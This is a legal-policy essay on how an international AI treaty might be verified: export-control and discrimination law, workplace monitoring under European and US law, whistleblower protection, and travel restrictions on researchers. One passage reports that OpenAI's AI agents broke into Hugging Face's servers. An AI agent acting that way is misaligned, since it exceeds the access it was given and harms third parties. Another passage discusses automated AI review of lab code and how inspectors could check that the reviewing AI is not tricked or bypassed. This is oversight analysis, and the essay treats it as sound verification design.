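An arrest in October gave supporters of exclusion a new example. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), an engineer hid a recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Tucker (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights or source code. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations, not with espionage, and Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

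Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) relays a Washington Post account of the argument that followed the arrest. The weapons maker Palmer Luckey and the investor Shaun Maguire again argued for hiring US citizens. Some OpenAI employees worried that the government would press the company not to hire foreigners. In April, a member of OpenAI's national security team had proposed a faster route to citizenship for foreign staff, and estimated that only half of the world's 300 top AI researchers were American.

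The case is a poor argument for extending the deemed-export rule. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the engineer had a green card, so the rule did not count him as a foreign person and would have let him see anything a citizen could. Prosecutors allege that he had no authority to enter the conference room. If so, a better lock would have made it harder for him to get in, whatever his nationality.

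Congress has considered a nationality-based ban, but for government laboratories. The GATE Act would bar Chinese, Russian, Iranian, North Korean and Cuban nationals from all 17 national laboratories, according to Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). The bill was introduced in the House on August 13, according to AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026), two months before the arrest. The arrest does not appear to have led to a federal rule on foreign staff at private AI labs by early December.

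### US discrimination law

A lab that reacted to the arrest by hiring only citizens would probably break the law. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, part of a 1986 immigration act, employers may not discriminate against "protected individuals" by citizenship status when hiring, recruiting or dismissing. These are citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders. Some green-card holders who put off applying for citizenship after becoming eligible are not protected. Employers may distinguish by citizenship status when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

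Export law rarely triggers that exception for this group, because it lets all of them see the same technology citizens can. So an employer who advertises a job for "US citizens only, because of export controls" has usually misread the rules.

Visa holders have less protection, because Section 1324b does not stop a company from preferring a citizen to someone on an H-1B visa. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects everyone from national-origin discrimination. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Title VII allows employers to require citizenship, unless the requirement is a cover for national-origin discrimination. A lab that hired visa holders from India and Germany but none from China would have trouble showing that it cared only about citizenship status. Courts have also allowed noncitizens to use Section 1981, a federal law passed after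 the Civil War, against discrimination in contracts, including employment.

In guidance issued in April 2023, the Justice Department told employers that export rules neither require nor authorize them to limit jobs to citizens, and advised them to keep the export check separate from the check on a new employee's right to work. The same month, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties. The department had found that the company combined the two checks and made green-card holders show an unexpired foreign passport, which neither check required of them. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay $132,000 after it excluded noncitizens and dual citizens from a project involving ITAR data.

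These sums help explain why employers keep making the mistake. A willful violation of the EAR can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, so a cautious lawyer may prefer to exclude too many people. Enforcement of the discrimination law also varies with the administration. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in August 2023 for discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying, then dropped the case in 2025. An AI monitoring law could correct the imbalance by protecting employers from export penalties if they classified the technology and checked the person's status in good faith.

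Congress has more freedom than employers do to treat foreign nationals differently. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that kept noncitizens out of most federal civil service jobs, because the agency that made it had no immigration or foreign-policy role. The Court suggested that it might have upheld the rule if Congress or the president had imposed it, and President Ford did so within months. States have much less freedom, since courts usually require them to have a compelling reason for treating lawfully resident foreigners differently. Courts would therefore probably let Congress, but not California, restrict foreign researchers' access to frontier models.

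### Canadian and European limits

A company outside the United States may still be liable under its own country's law when it follows an American rule. Bell Helicopter's factory near Montreal turned down a Haitian-born Canadian for an internship because ITAR restricted Haitian nationals. He complained to Quebec's human rights commission. Bell settled in 2008, so the case did not establish whether complying with ITAR was a defense.

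In 2015, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on a discrimination case against the aircraft maker Bombardier. The company had refused to train Javed Latif, a Canadian pilot born in Pakistan, because US officials had denied him security approval. Latif lost because the evidence did not show that the officials had acted on his ethnic or national origin. But the court added that a company may be liable if it blindly follows a foreign authority's discriminatory decision. An AI company's Canadian branch therefore could not escape liability for discrimination simply because its San Francisco head office had forwarded a letter from the US government.

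European judges have applied a similar principle to a United Nations obligation. In 2006 the Security Council called on states to prevent specialized teaching of Iranians in subjects that could aid Iran's sensitive nuclear work. The Netherlands responded by barring Iranian nationals from certain nuclear sites and courses unless a minister granted an exemption. Several Iranians sued, and two lower courts ruled for them.

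The Dutch Supreme Court agreed in December 2012. The Security Council had left states some choice about how to comply, so the government had to justify the distinction it chose. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was a legitimate aim, but the government had not shown good enough reason to exclude Iranians as a group. It could have assessed applicants individually, and someone of another nationality could also take nuclear knowledge to Iran. The European Court of Human Rights likewise requires "very weighty reasons" when a government treats people differently solely because of nationality.

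Drafters of an AI agreement could easily repeat the Dutch mistake. If China broke the agreement, for example, other members might want to stop Chinese nationals from learning certain training methods. If a clause named Chinese nationals, a European government would have to either break the agreement or defy its own courts, unless it could show that individual checks would not work. If the clause instead required states to "prevent transfers of restricted knowledge" to China, the government could examine each person's ties and conduct.

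Private employers in Europe also face restrictions. France's labor code forbids discrimination based on a person's origin, or on their real or supposed membership of a nation. In the UK, the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality, and an employer generally cannot justify direct discrimination, even with a good reason. The act allows nationality rules that UK legislation requires and proportionate measures to safeguard national security. An American export order does not meet the first exception because it is not UK legislation, but a company with a London office might argue that following the order also protected British security.

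### The lab's 400 foreign nationals

Suppose 240 of the lab's 400 foreign nationals are in San Francisco, 100 are in Paris and 60 are in London. Of those in San Francisco, 90 have green cards, 10 are refugees or have asylum, and 140 are on work visas. Only those 140 are foreign persons under US export law.

An order like the one Anthropic received would affect the offices abroad more, because US law treats a French citizen in Paris as a foreign person. If 20 of the 400 researchers in Paris and London are US citizens or green-card holders, the other 380 would lose access to the model, along with the 140 visa holders in San Francisco. That is 520 of the lab's 1,000 researchers. Many of them would be working in the country where they are citizens, with no connection to any country the United States considers hostile.

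An order limited to controlled chip technology would have a much smaller effect. Suppose 30 people in San Francisco work on such technology and eight of them hold work visas. Five come from partner countries and qualify for an exception. The other three are Chinese citizens, so the lab applies for three licenses and blocks their access to the chip repository until it receives a decision. They can work on language models in the meantime.

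| Researcher | Status under US civilian export rules | What the lab may do | What would invite a discrimination claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-card holder born in Iran, San Francisco | Not a foreign person | Give her the same access as a citizen | Demanding her Iranian passport |
| Russian with asylum, San Francisco | Not a foreign person | Give her the same access as a citizen | Rejecting her because a job is "export-controlled" |
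| Iranian-born Canadian on a work visa, San Francisco | Canadian | Check whether her work needs a license for Canada | Treating her as Iranian because of her birthplace |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa, San Francisco | Chinese | Keep her away from controlled chip files until she has a license | Barring her from every unreleased model when no rule requires it |
| Moroccan citizen, Paris | Moroccan | Screen her contacts if the technology is controlled | Excluding her because of her passport |
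| Chinese citizen, London | Chinese | Screen her contacts, and restrict access where UK law allows | Relying only on an instruction from head office |

The lab should collect nationality data only from people whose work involves controlled technology, and only after offering them the job. The export compliance team could keep the passport records and tell managers only which repositories each person may open. Managers who never see the records will find it harder to use them in promotion decisions.

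## Monitoring researchers at work

Vetting and export rules determine which files and models a researcher may open, while workplace monitoring records what she does with them. The lab already has much of this information. Its security software logs when she copies files to a USB stick, its code repository saves every change under her name, and its badge system records each door she opens. The lab's servers also store her messages and the questions she has typed into its internal models.

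Inspectors looking for restricted research would learn the most from code and records of training runs, since nobody can test a new training method without writing code for it. Badge records and cameras could show people regularly using a room that the lab had not declared, though not what they were working on. Scher notes that companies already use network activity and badge logs to catch employees secretly working a second job. Messages might reveal a plan to break the ban, but they would also reveal illnesses, quarrels with managers and attempts to organize a union.

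If a statute gave the lab's logs to outside inspectors, the state itself would be interfering with researchers' private lives. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), by contrast, the European Court of Human Rights said that a private supermarket's hidden cameras were not an interference by the state, so Spain only had to make sure that its courts protected the employees' privacy. A verification regime would therefore have to meet at least the court's rules for private employers.

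### The test in Bărbulescu v. Romania

Bogdan Bărbulescu worked in sales for a private company in Bucharest, which had asked him to set up a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him. Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

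In 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by eleven votes to six that Romania had violated an employee's right to private life and correspondence, according to the court's *Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017). The Grand Chamber found that the Romanian courts had failed to weigh his privacy properly against the company's interests. Its judgment does not forbid employers from reading messages in all cases, and it lists six factors that national courts should consider.

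**Notice.** An employer should normally tell employees in advance that it may monitor them, and how. Bărbulescu had signed the ban on personal use and a notice that a colleague had lost her job for breaking it, but neither document mentioned that the company might read his messages. A handbook that says "we may monitor our systems" would likewise be poor warning that foreign inspectors might read a researcher's chats.

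Recording who wrote to whom is less intrusive than reading the messages themselves. Courts should also ask whether the employer monitored all communications or only some, for how long, and how many people saw the results. Bărbulescu's employer had recorded all his messages in real time.

The employer needs a legitimate reason for monitoring, and a stronger one if it reads the content of messages. A Romanian court had mentioned the risks of damage to computer systems and leaks of trade secrets. The Grand Chamber called these risks theoretical because nothing suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to them. An AI lab can point to actual thefts in its industry, which would help justify logging access to model weights but would be a weaker reason for reading the messages of researchers who have no such access.

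The courts should have asked whether the company could have achieved its aim without reading the messages. A lab that wants to know whether someone copied its weights can usually check the file logs instead.

**Consequences.** Dismissal is the most severe penalty an employer can impose, so it calls for closer scrutiny. It also matters whether the employer used the monitoring results only for the declared purpose. A lab that collected logs to prove compliance and then used them to rank researchers' productivity would have trouble justifying that second use.

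Safeguards should, in particular, stop an employer from reading content without first warning the employee. The employee must also be able to take the matter to a court that can examine all of these questions.

Bărbulescu won his case but received no damages. He had asked for about €260,000, and the court decided that its finding of a violation was sufficient compensation.

### Why the court accepted hidden cameras

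The employees in *López Ribalda* lost by 14 votes to three, even though they had no warning of the hidden cameras in their workplace, Strasbourg Observers (2019) reports. The manager of a Spanish supermarket had installed cameras after noticing large losses over several months. He told the staff about the visible ones at the entrances and exits but not about the hidden ones over the checkouts. The recordings showed employees stealing, and the company dismissed them.

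The monitoring was narrow in most other respects. The hidden cameras covered only the checkout area and ran for ten days, until the manager knew who was responsible. Only the manager, the company's legal representative and a union representative saw the recordings before the employees learned of them. The company used the recordings only to find and discipline the thieves. Since several employees seemed to be involved, warning any of them might have kept the company from identifying the thieves.

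*López Ribalda* gives labs only limited support for using hidden cameras. The court required a "weighty justification" for the secrecy and took into account that the employees had not used their remedies under data protection law, as *European Court Holds Secret Surveillance Did Not Violate Employees’ Privacy* explains. The court also said that employees can expect much less privacy at a checkout than in a closed office. A lab might be allowed to hide a camera in one server room for two weeks after someone had tampered with the machines, but it almost certainly could not keep permanent hidden cameras in research offices.

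### Works councils and regulators' fines

A German works council could stop a lab from using monitoring software. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. German courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer has another purpose, so it covers most logging tools. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

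The council has no such veto where a statute leaves the employer no choice. A law specifying exactly what labs must log would therefore remove most of the council's power, but the council would keep that power if each lab could choose its own software. Drafters could specify what information inspectors must receive and let employees' representatives negotiate how the lab collects it.

In France, the lab's Paris office would have to consult its elected staff committee, the *comité social et économique*, before deciding to introduce any means of monitoring employees. The committee can hire an expert and give an opinion. It cannot veto the plan, but it can delay it. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's rollout of new AI tools because the company had started before the consultation was over. Employers must also tell each employee about a monitoring system beforehand. Since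 a 2001 case involving Nikon, French employers have generally not been allowed to read messages that an employee has marked as personal, even on a work computer.

Regulators can impose much larger costs than the European Court of Human Rights. In December 2023 the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million for tracking workers too closely through their handheld scanners. One measure flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and others recorded pauses in work. France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million in December 2025.

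Smaller cases are closer to what an AI lab might do. In December 2024 the CNIL fined a property company €40,000 for using software that took regular screenshots and counted time without keyboard or mouse activity as idle, and for continuously recording video and sound of employees. In 2025 Italy's regulator fined the Lombardy regional government €50,000, partly because it kept records of employees' web browsing for a year. The same year, the CNIL fined the Paris department store La Samaritaine €100,000 for hiding cameras with microphones in fake smoke detectors. Like the supermarket in *López Ribalda*, the store had suffered thefts, but it had not documented why it needed secret cameras or how long it would need them.

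### What US employers may monitor

The main US law on reading other people's messages is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, and its exceptions cover most workplace monitoring. The act forbids intercepting messages in transit unless one party consents, so employers ask their staff to accept a monitoring policy. It also has an exception for telephone equipment used in the ordinary course of business. For stored messages, it exempts the service provider, which for work email is usually the employer. These exceptions don't let a manager use a saved password to open a researcher's private Gmail account.

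The act is stricter when the government wants the messages. Officials generally need a warrant to compel a provider to hand over recent stored email. But a company may voluntarily disclose its employees' work email, because the ban on voluntary disclosure applies only to services offered to the public. An inspector could therefore get the email without a warrant by asking the company for it, unless the request amounted to the kind of government pressure that turns a private search into state action.

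Some states require employers to notify workers of monitoring. New York employers must tell new employees in writing that they monitor email, calls or internet use, and get a signed or electronic acknowledgement. Penalties start at $500 and rise to $3,000 for repeat violations, too little to deter an AI company. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws, though Connecticut allows secret monitoring when an employer has reasonable grounds to suspect lawbreaking. California's notice requirements come from its consumer privacy act. The state also requires everyone's consent before anyone records a confidential conversation, so an AI company could not secretly record video meetings at its San Francisco office.

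The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. Employers may not spy on this activity or give the impression that they are. The act excludes supervisors, so it would not protect some senior researchers.

In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, proposed a much broader rule. The board would presume that an employer had broken the law if its monitoring, taken as a whole, would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from protected activity. Her successor, William Cowen, withdrew the proposal, which the board had not adopted, in February 2025. The board lacked the quorum it needs to decide cases for most of 2025 and regained it in December. The older ban on spying remains in place, but an employee has to show more than comprehensive logging to prove a violation.

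### Why labs want more monitoring

The October 2026 arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room gave labs a new reason to monitor their staff. According to the Department of Justice, OpenAI found an encrypted recorder about two days after it was installed. The room had no camera at the time. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed the engineer near the room about six times in September. OpenAI then added a camera, which allegedly filmed him entering and checking behind the television. The complaint also cites questions he asked a productivity tool about meeting rooms and calendars.

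This evidence supports keeping some logs, since OpenAI could not have searched records it had never made, but it doesn't support reading everyone's messages. The company looked at one person's movements and searches after it had found a device, and the extra camera covered one room for a short time. Monitoring of that kind would have a good chance of being upheld under *López Ribalda*. Researchers interviewed in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls on what employees can access, which would also reduce the need to watch them.

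Labs were adding security staff before the arrest. OpenAI hired an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years as head of corporate security in August 2025. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has also hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own staff. Meta keeps most employees out of the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that people have applied for jobs under false identities, and that foreign states or competitors could pressure employees after they join.

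People who have worked in intelligence know how to find spies, but they may be used to employees who accepted intrusive monitoring along with their clearances. The monitoring tools they use to find spies can also reveal who has spoken to an outside safety group.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organization, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied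 that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Its statement gave no further details.

The researchers dispute this in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they followed the company's norms at the time. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He says the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

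Wang says the company gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting, then failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said which messages or documents broke which policy. But Wang's case shows why logs need interpretation, since a log would record that she had opened an executive's email whether she was snooping or had clicked on the wrong message. Korbak and colleagues also say the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to talk to outside experts, and ask OpenAI to write down what is allowed. A verification regime that depends on researchers talking to inspectors would need such rules even more.

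### Protecting whistleblowers from the logs

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, would probably not have protected the researchers' contacts with METR. It covers employees of frontier AI developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act on it. The act does not cover reports to outside nonprofits such as METR. An older California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking, but only if they report it to a public body or within the company.

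An international verification body is not on the list either, so a San Francisco researcher who told its inspectors about a secret training run could lack whistleblower protection. A statute implementing an AI agreement should name the body as a protected recipient and cover every employee, since an engineer who maintains the chips may notice a violation before the safety team does.

The National Labor Relations Act may not protect employees who sign a petition about how fast their company should develop AI, because the petition concerns the company's products. The letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed one such petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Act would be more likely to protect employees who sign a petition against monitoring software, because that concerns working conditions.

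The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, which since August 2026 have included the AI Act. They may report inside the company or directly to an authority, and may go public if, for example, the public is in imminent danger or the authority has failed to act. If an employer then punishes them, it has to prove that it had another reason. French law also expressly protects reports of violations of international agreements that France has ratified. Once France ratified an AI treaty, a researcher in Paris could therefore report a breach of it with legal protection, even if the EU had not yet legislated.

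These protections do little if the company can use its own logs to identify the source. The directive requires companies to keep a whistleblower's identity from everyone except the staff authorized to handle reports, which is difficult if the security team can read every message. A monitoring law should provide a reporting channel outside the lab's network and forbid searching the logs to identify who used it. The system should also record every search by security staff, so that an independent reviewer can check whether any were aimed at a source.

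The lab could still investigate theft. If it suspected that someone had sent model weights to a competitor, it could search for large file transfers without reading researchers' messages to inspectors or regulators. Leaving those messages unread would make some leaks harder to trace, but it would give researchers a safer way to report violations that inspectors might otherwise miss.

### Two designs for the Paris office

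Suppose the verification body wants to check the work of all 250 researchers in Paris. It could have inspectors read the raw logs, including messages, code, badge records and camera footage. Or it could use what Scher calls AI-assisted code review, in which software inside the lab examines code and experiment records but releases only findings about restricted research. The table applies the *Bărbulescu* factors to both options.

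| Factor | Inspectors read raw logs | Automated review releases findings |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Possible, but researchers cannot know who will read what | The lab can list the files it reviews and what counts as a finding |
| Extent | Everything, including private messages | Code and experiment records, with no messages or cameras |
| Reasons | A general fear of cheating, which is weak for reading content | The same fear, but for checking work that belongs to the lab |
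| Less intrusive methods | Automated review is an obvious alternative | Few alternatives would check the same code |
| Consequences | Inspectors could pass on gossip, illness or criticism of the treaty | A finding could end a career, so a person must check it first |
| Safeguards | Hard to enforce once copies leave the lab | The researcher sees the finding and can challenge it in court |

Reading the raw logs would probably fail, mainly because inspectors would see so much unrelated to the ban. Automated review has a good chance of passing if the lab keeps it narrow. The software still processes personal data, even if no human reads most of it, so the lab would need a lawful basis and have to consult the staff committee.

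Limiting the review to code also keeps false alarms manageable. If each researcher produced 200 messages and other records a day, the software would examine 50,000 items daily, and wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 would raise 50 false alarms. If it examined only code, and each researcher made two changes a day, the same error rate would produce one false alarm every two days. A trained reviewer in Paris could check each one before anything went to the inspectors.

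The inspectors' main worry would be that the lab controls the software. Scher warns that they would need to know the review happens every time and that nobody can trick the AI doing it. They could test the AI by submitting disguised examples of restricted research. They could also compare a digital fingerprint of the reviewed code with one of the code that ran on the lab's chips, which would reveal any code that skipped the review.

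The lab could keep the raw logs sealed in Paris for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. If human reviewers upheld a finding, inspectors could ask a judge or an independent authority to open the records of the people involved for the relevant dates. Neither design would detect a researcher who did restricted work at home on her own computer.

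## Tracking travel and restricting later jobs

Workplace monitoring stops when a researcher leaves the building, and nearly all of it ends when she leaves the company. Both gaps would concern a verification body, because she could continue restricted research at a secret project abroad or teach the methods of that research to a new employer. To address this, Article IX of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website would have the international agency monitor former researchers' jobs and whereabouts.

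A government can track or restrict travel with rules of varying strictness. Suppose Camille Roux, the fictional researcher in the Paris office, plans a week in Montreal. Under the mildest rule, she would report the trip after coming home. A stricter rule would require notice before she left, so that officials could warn or question her but not stop her. A permission rule would require her to wait for approval, which officials could refuse. A ban would keep her in France whatever the reason for the trip. Privacy law applies to all four rules, but the right to leave a country mainly limits the permission rule and the ban.

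### The right to leave a country

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to restrict the right to leave a country only by law, and only when necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant, said in 1999 that a restriction must also be the least intrusive one that would work. The committee said, for example, that a state may not stop someone from leaving merely because she holds state secrets.

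Protocol 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the same right in almost the same words, and people can enforce it at the European Court of Human Rights. France has ratified it but the UK has not, so researchers in London would have to rely mostly on their right to private life. EU law adds protection for EU citizens going to another member state. A government may stop them only if their own conduct poses a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat, so having once worked on a training method that was legal at the time would not be enough.

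The United States ratified the covenant in 1992 but declared that its courts could not apply it directly. American researchers instead depend on the Constitution, which protects foreign travel less strongly than travel between U.S. states.

### The American passport cases

In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had not authorized the State Department to refuse passports because of people's beliefs or associations. The painter Rockwell Kent had wanted to attend a peace meeting in Helsinki, but the department believed he was a communist and refused him a passport when he would not sign a statement about whether he was. The Court called the right to travel part of the liberty that the Fifth Amendment protects, but left open how far Congress could restrict it.

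In 1950, Congress made it a crime to apply for a passport while belonging to a communist organization that was under a final order to register with the government. The Supreme Court struck this law down in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964) because it treated all members alike, regardless of how active they were, whether they knew the organization's aims, or why they were traveling. Even a member who wanted to read old manuscripts in Oxford would have committed a crime by applying for a passport. A law that banned foreign travel by everyone who had ever done restricted research would have the same defect.

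The government won a case in which it had restricted one person's travel because of his own conduct. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, announced a campaign to expose the agency's officers and traveled abroad to carry it out. The State Department revoked his passport in 1979. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the decision 7–2 and said that freedom to travel abroad is subordinate to national security and foreign policy.

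Restrictions on a destination are also easier to defend than restrictions on a profession. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the Court let the State Department refuse to validate passports for travel to Cuba, and the rule applied to nearly everyone. The US government could therefore probably stop a researcher who was helping a secret foreign project, or restrict travel to the country that ran it. It would have much more trouble confining all 600 researchers in San Francisco to the United States.

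None of these cases concerned a duty to report a trip, which US law seldom imposes on private citizens. Registered sex offenders are one of the few groups with such a duty. They must report foreign travel 21 days in advance and can go to prison for up to ten years if they don't. Researchers would probably resent the comparison, and a court might ask why people who haven't been convicted of a crime need similar treatment.

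### Russians who once knew state secrets

The European Court of Human Rights has ruled three times on travel bans similar to those a strict AI treaty might require. All three cases came from Russia, which could bar people who had seen top secret information from going abroad for five years after their last access to it, and in some cases for ten.

In 1977 Arkadiy Bartik joined a state agency that designed rockets and space equipment, and he resigned in August 1996. Early the next year his father, who lived in Germany, fell ill. Bartik applied for a passport, but the authorities refused him one until 2001. The Russian courts upheld the refusal after checking that the information he had known was still secret. When the ban expired, he had been unable to travel abroad for 24 years.

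In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the court unanimously found a violation of Protocol 4. It accepted that protecting national security was a legitimate aim, but saw no link between that aim and the ban. The Soviet Union had censored letters and restricted contact with foreigners, so stopping people from leaving had helped to protect secrets. Once Russians could write to foreigners and meet them freely, someone who wanted to reveal a secret no longer needed to travel abroad. The ban also applied regardless of the purpose or length of the trip, and no Russian authority had considered whether a milder measure would be enough.

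In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), Russia argued that consent made a difference. Sergey Soltysyak, an officer at the Baikonur launch site, had signed a contract accepting travel restrictions and received a 20 percent pay rise for his access to secrets. After he retired, he could not get the passport he needed for most foreign travel. The court held that neither his signature nor his military status could justify a restriction that didn't achieve its purpose. It dismissed the government's fear that foreign agents might abduct him as "mere conjecture", since nobody had assessed the risk in his case. Russia was by then the only one of the Council of Europe's 47 members with such a ban, so it needed a particularly compelling justification.

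Ten more people won in *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018). One of them, Igor Boldyrev, had visited his parents in Estonia more than ten times while serving in the army. After he left, the authorities refused him a passport, and a Moscow court said his mother's poor health was "of no legal significance". She died in 2009 and he missed the funeral. Other applicants had vacationed abroad while they still had access to current secrets, which made it hard to believe that traveling afterward was the greater danger. The European Court also rejected the argument that they had given up their rights by contract, because the contracts were standard forms they could not negotiate.

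An AI lab's best ideas are even easier to send abroad than rocket data, since a researcher could explain many of them in a short message. A travel ban meant to stop her from leaking methods would therefore fail for the same reason as Russia's. A government could make a better argument if it feared that she would join a secret project, since she would have to travel there if the project kept its staff offline in one guarded building, as it might. But that argument supports only restricting a particular suspect's travel to a particular place. The court said in *Berkovich* that limits on travel to war zones may be a reasonable precaution and are not comparable to a ban on leaving the country.

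European judges can often take the passport of someone facing criminal charges, and the court has treated this as potentially lawful if proportionate. If France made restricted research a crime, its judges could use that power without a special travel rule for researchers.

### Athletes who report where they are

France's anti-doping rules are a closer precedent for tracking whereabouts. They require elite athletes in a "testing pool" to tell the national anti-doping agency where they will be, so that testers can arrive unannounced. At the time a group of athletes and players' unions challenged the system, athletes had to file their daily schedule three months ahead, including weekends, and choose an hour between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m. when a tester could find them. Three failures to comply within 18 months led to a penalty. One player complained that his children often saw inspectors on the doorstep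 at 6 a.m., though he had never missed a test.

In *National Federation of Sportspersons' Associations and Unions (FNASS) and Others v. France* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights agreed that requiring athletes to report their whereabouts for drug testing seriously interfered with their private lives, in a way most working people never face. But it found no violation, because doping endangers athletes and the young people who copy them, and some drugs are detectable only for a short time, so testers need to know where to find someone that day. The court held that Protocol 4 did not apply, so it did not examine the merits of the freedom-of-movement complaint.

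This ruling is the best authority a defender of Article IX could cite. It shows that a European state may make private citizens disclose their movements. Preventing an AI catastrophe is also a more important aim than fair sport. It would also help if many countries had joined the agreement, since the court relied on broad international support for anti-doping rules.

But a tester who finds an athlete can take a sample that shows whether she has doped, while an inspector who finds a researcher in a café learns almost nothing about her research. The evidence of that research is in code and experiment records, which don't disappear within hours as traces of doping can. The French rules were also precise. A place in the pool lasted a year before the agency had to renew it, and athletes could object beforehand and appeal to France's highest administrative court. Most of them were still competing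 or had competed within the past three years, whereas Article IX would cover people who had left the field long ago.

### What three democracies require

The United States, Taiwan and South Korea monitor or restrict the movements of some people with sensitive knowledge, but none applies its rules to a whole profession.

*Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires US clearance holders to submit an itinerary and get approval before private foreign travel. They must report any change to the approved itinerary within five business days of returning. The rule also covers people in sensitive government posts who have no clearance. An agency may refuse a trip that it considers too dangerous, and someone who goes anyway can lose their clearance. The trip itself is not a crime, and the duty ends when the person leaves the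 post.

ODNI guidance lets agencies soften the rule by approving a list of countries in advance, or by setting conditions under which staff need neither report a trip nor get approval. One reason to do this is the workload. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* says the Defense Department recognized early on that contractors, with more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 sites, would struggle to enter every trip individually.

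Taiwan's rule covers only travel to China. Under a 2022 amendment to its law on relations with China, people who work on "national core key technologies" with government funding above a set level need approval to go there, both during the funded work and for three years after it ends. Anyone who travels without approval can be fined NT$2 million to NT$10 million, or roughly $60,000 to $300,000. The first list of technologies, published in December 2023, included methods for making advanced chips. The rule doesn't cover engineers who have never worked on a government-funded project, even if they know more about these technologies than the people it does cover.

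South Korea uses contracts to restrict later jobs. Under a 2022 law on strategic industries, a company that holds a designated technology, such as advanced memory chips, can ask the government to designate an employee as a specialist, with the employee's consent. The company may then sign a contract with her that limits moves to foreign competitors for a stated period and requires her to report her next job. If the company fears a leak abroad, it can ask the government for records of when she has entered and left the country.

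A specialist who breaks the contract mostly faces a civil lawsuit, but one who takes the technology abroad can face at least five years in prison. In a 2024 civil case over an ordinary company agreement, an engineer who had designed memory chips at SK hynix had joined its American rival Micron, despite promising not to work for a competitor for two years. A Seoul court ordered him to stop working there until the two years were up, or pay SK hynix 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day he continued.

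| | United States | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Clearance holders and people in sensitive posts | People in government-funded work on core technologies | Specialists whom the government designates at a company's request |
| Measure | Approval before private foreign travel, with exceptions | Approval before travel to China | Contract limits on foreign jobs, and access to border records |
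| How long | While in the post | During the work and for three years afterward | The period in the contract |
| Penalty | Loss of clearance | Fine of NT$2–10 million | Damages or a court order, and prison for taking the technology abroad |

Each rule depends on the person having accepted a clearance, public money or a contract. That consent would do less to justify restrictions in Europe after *Berkovich*, particularly if refusing meant losing the job. Taiwan's rule is the most useful model for an AI agreement because it names the country of concern and ends after three years, though a fixed period would still need to be justified in each case if officials could refuse trips.

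### Phone locations and passenger lists

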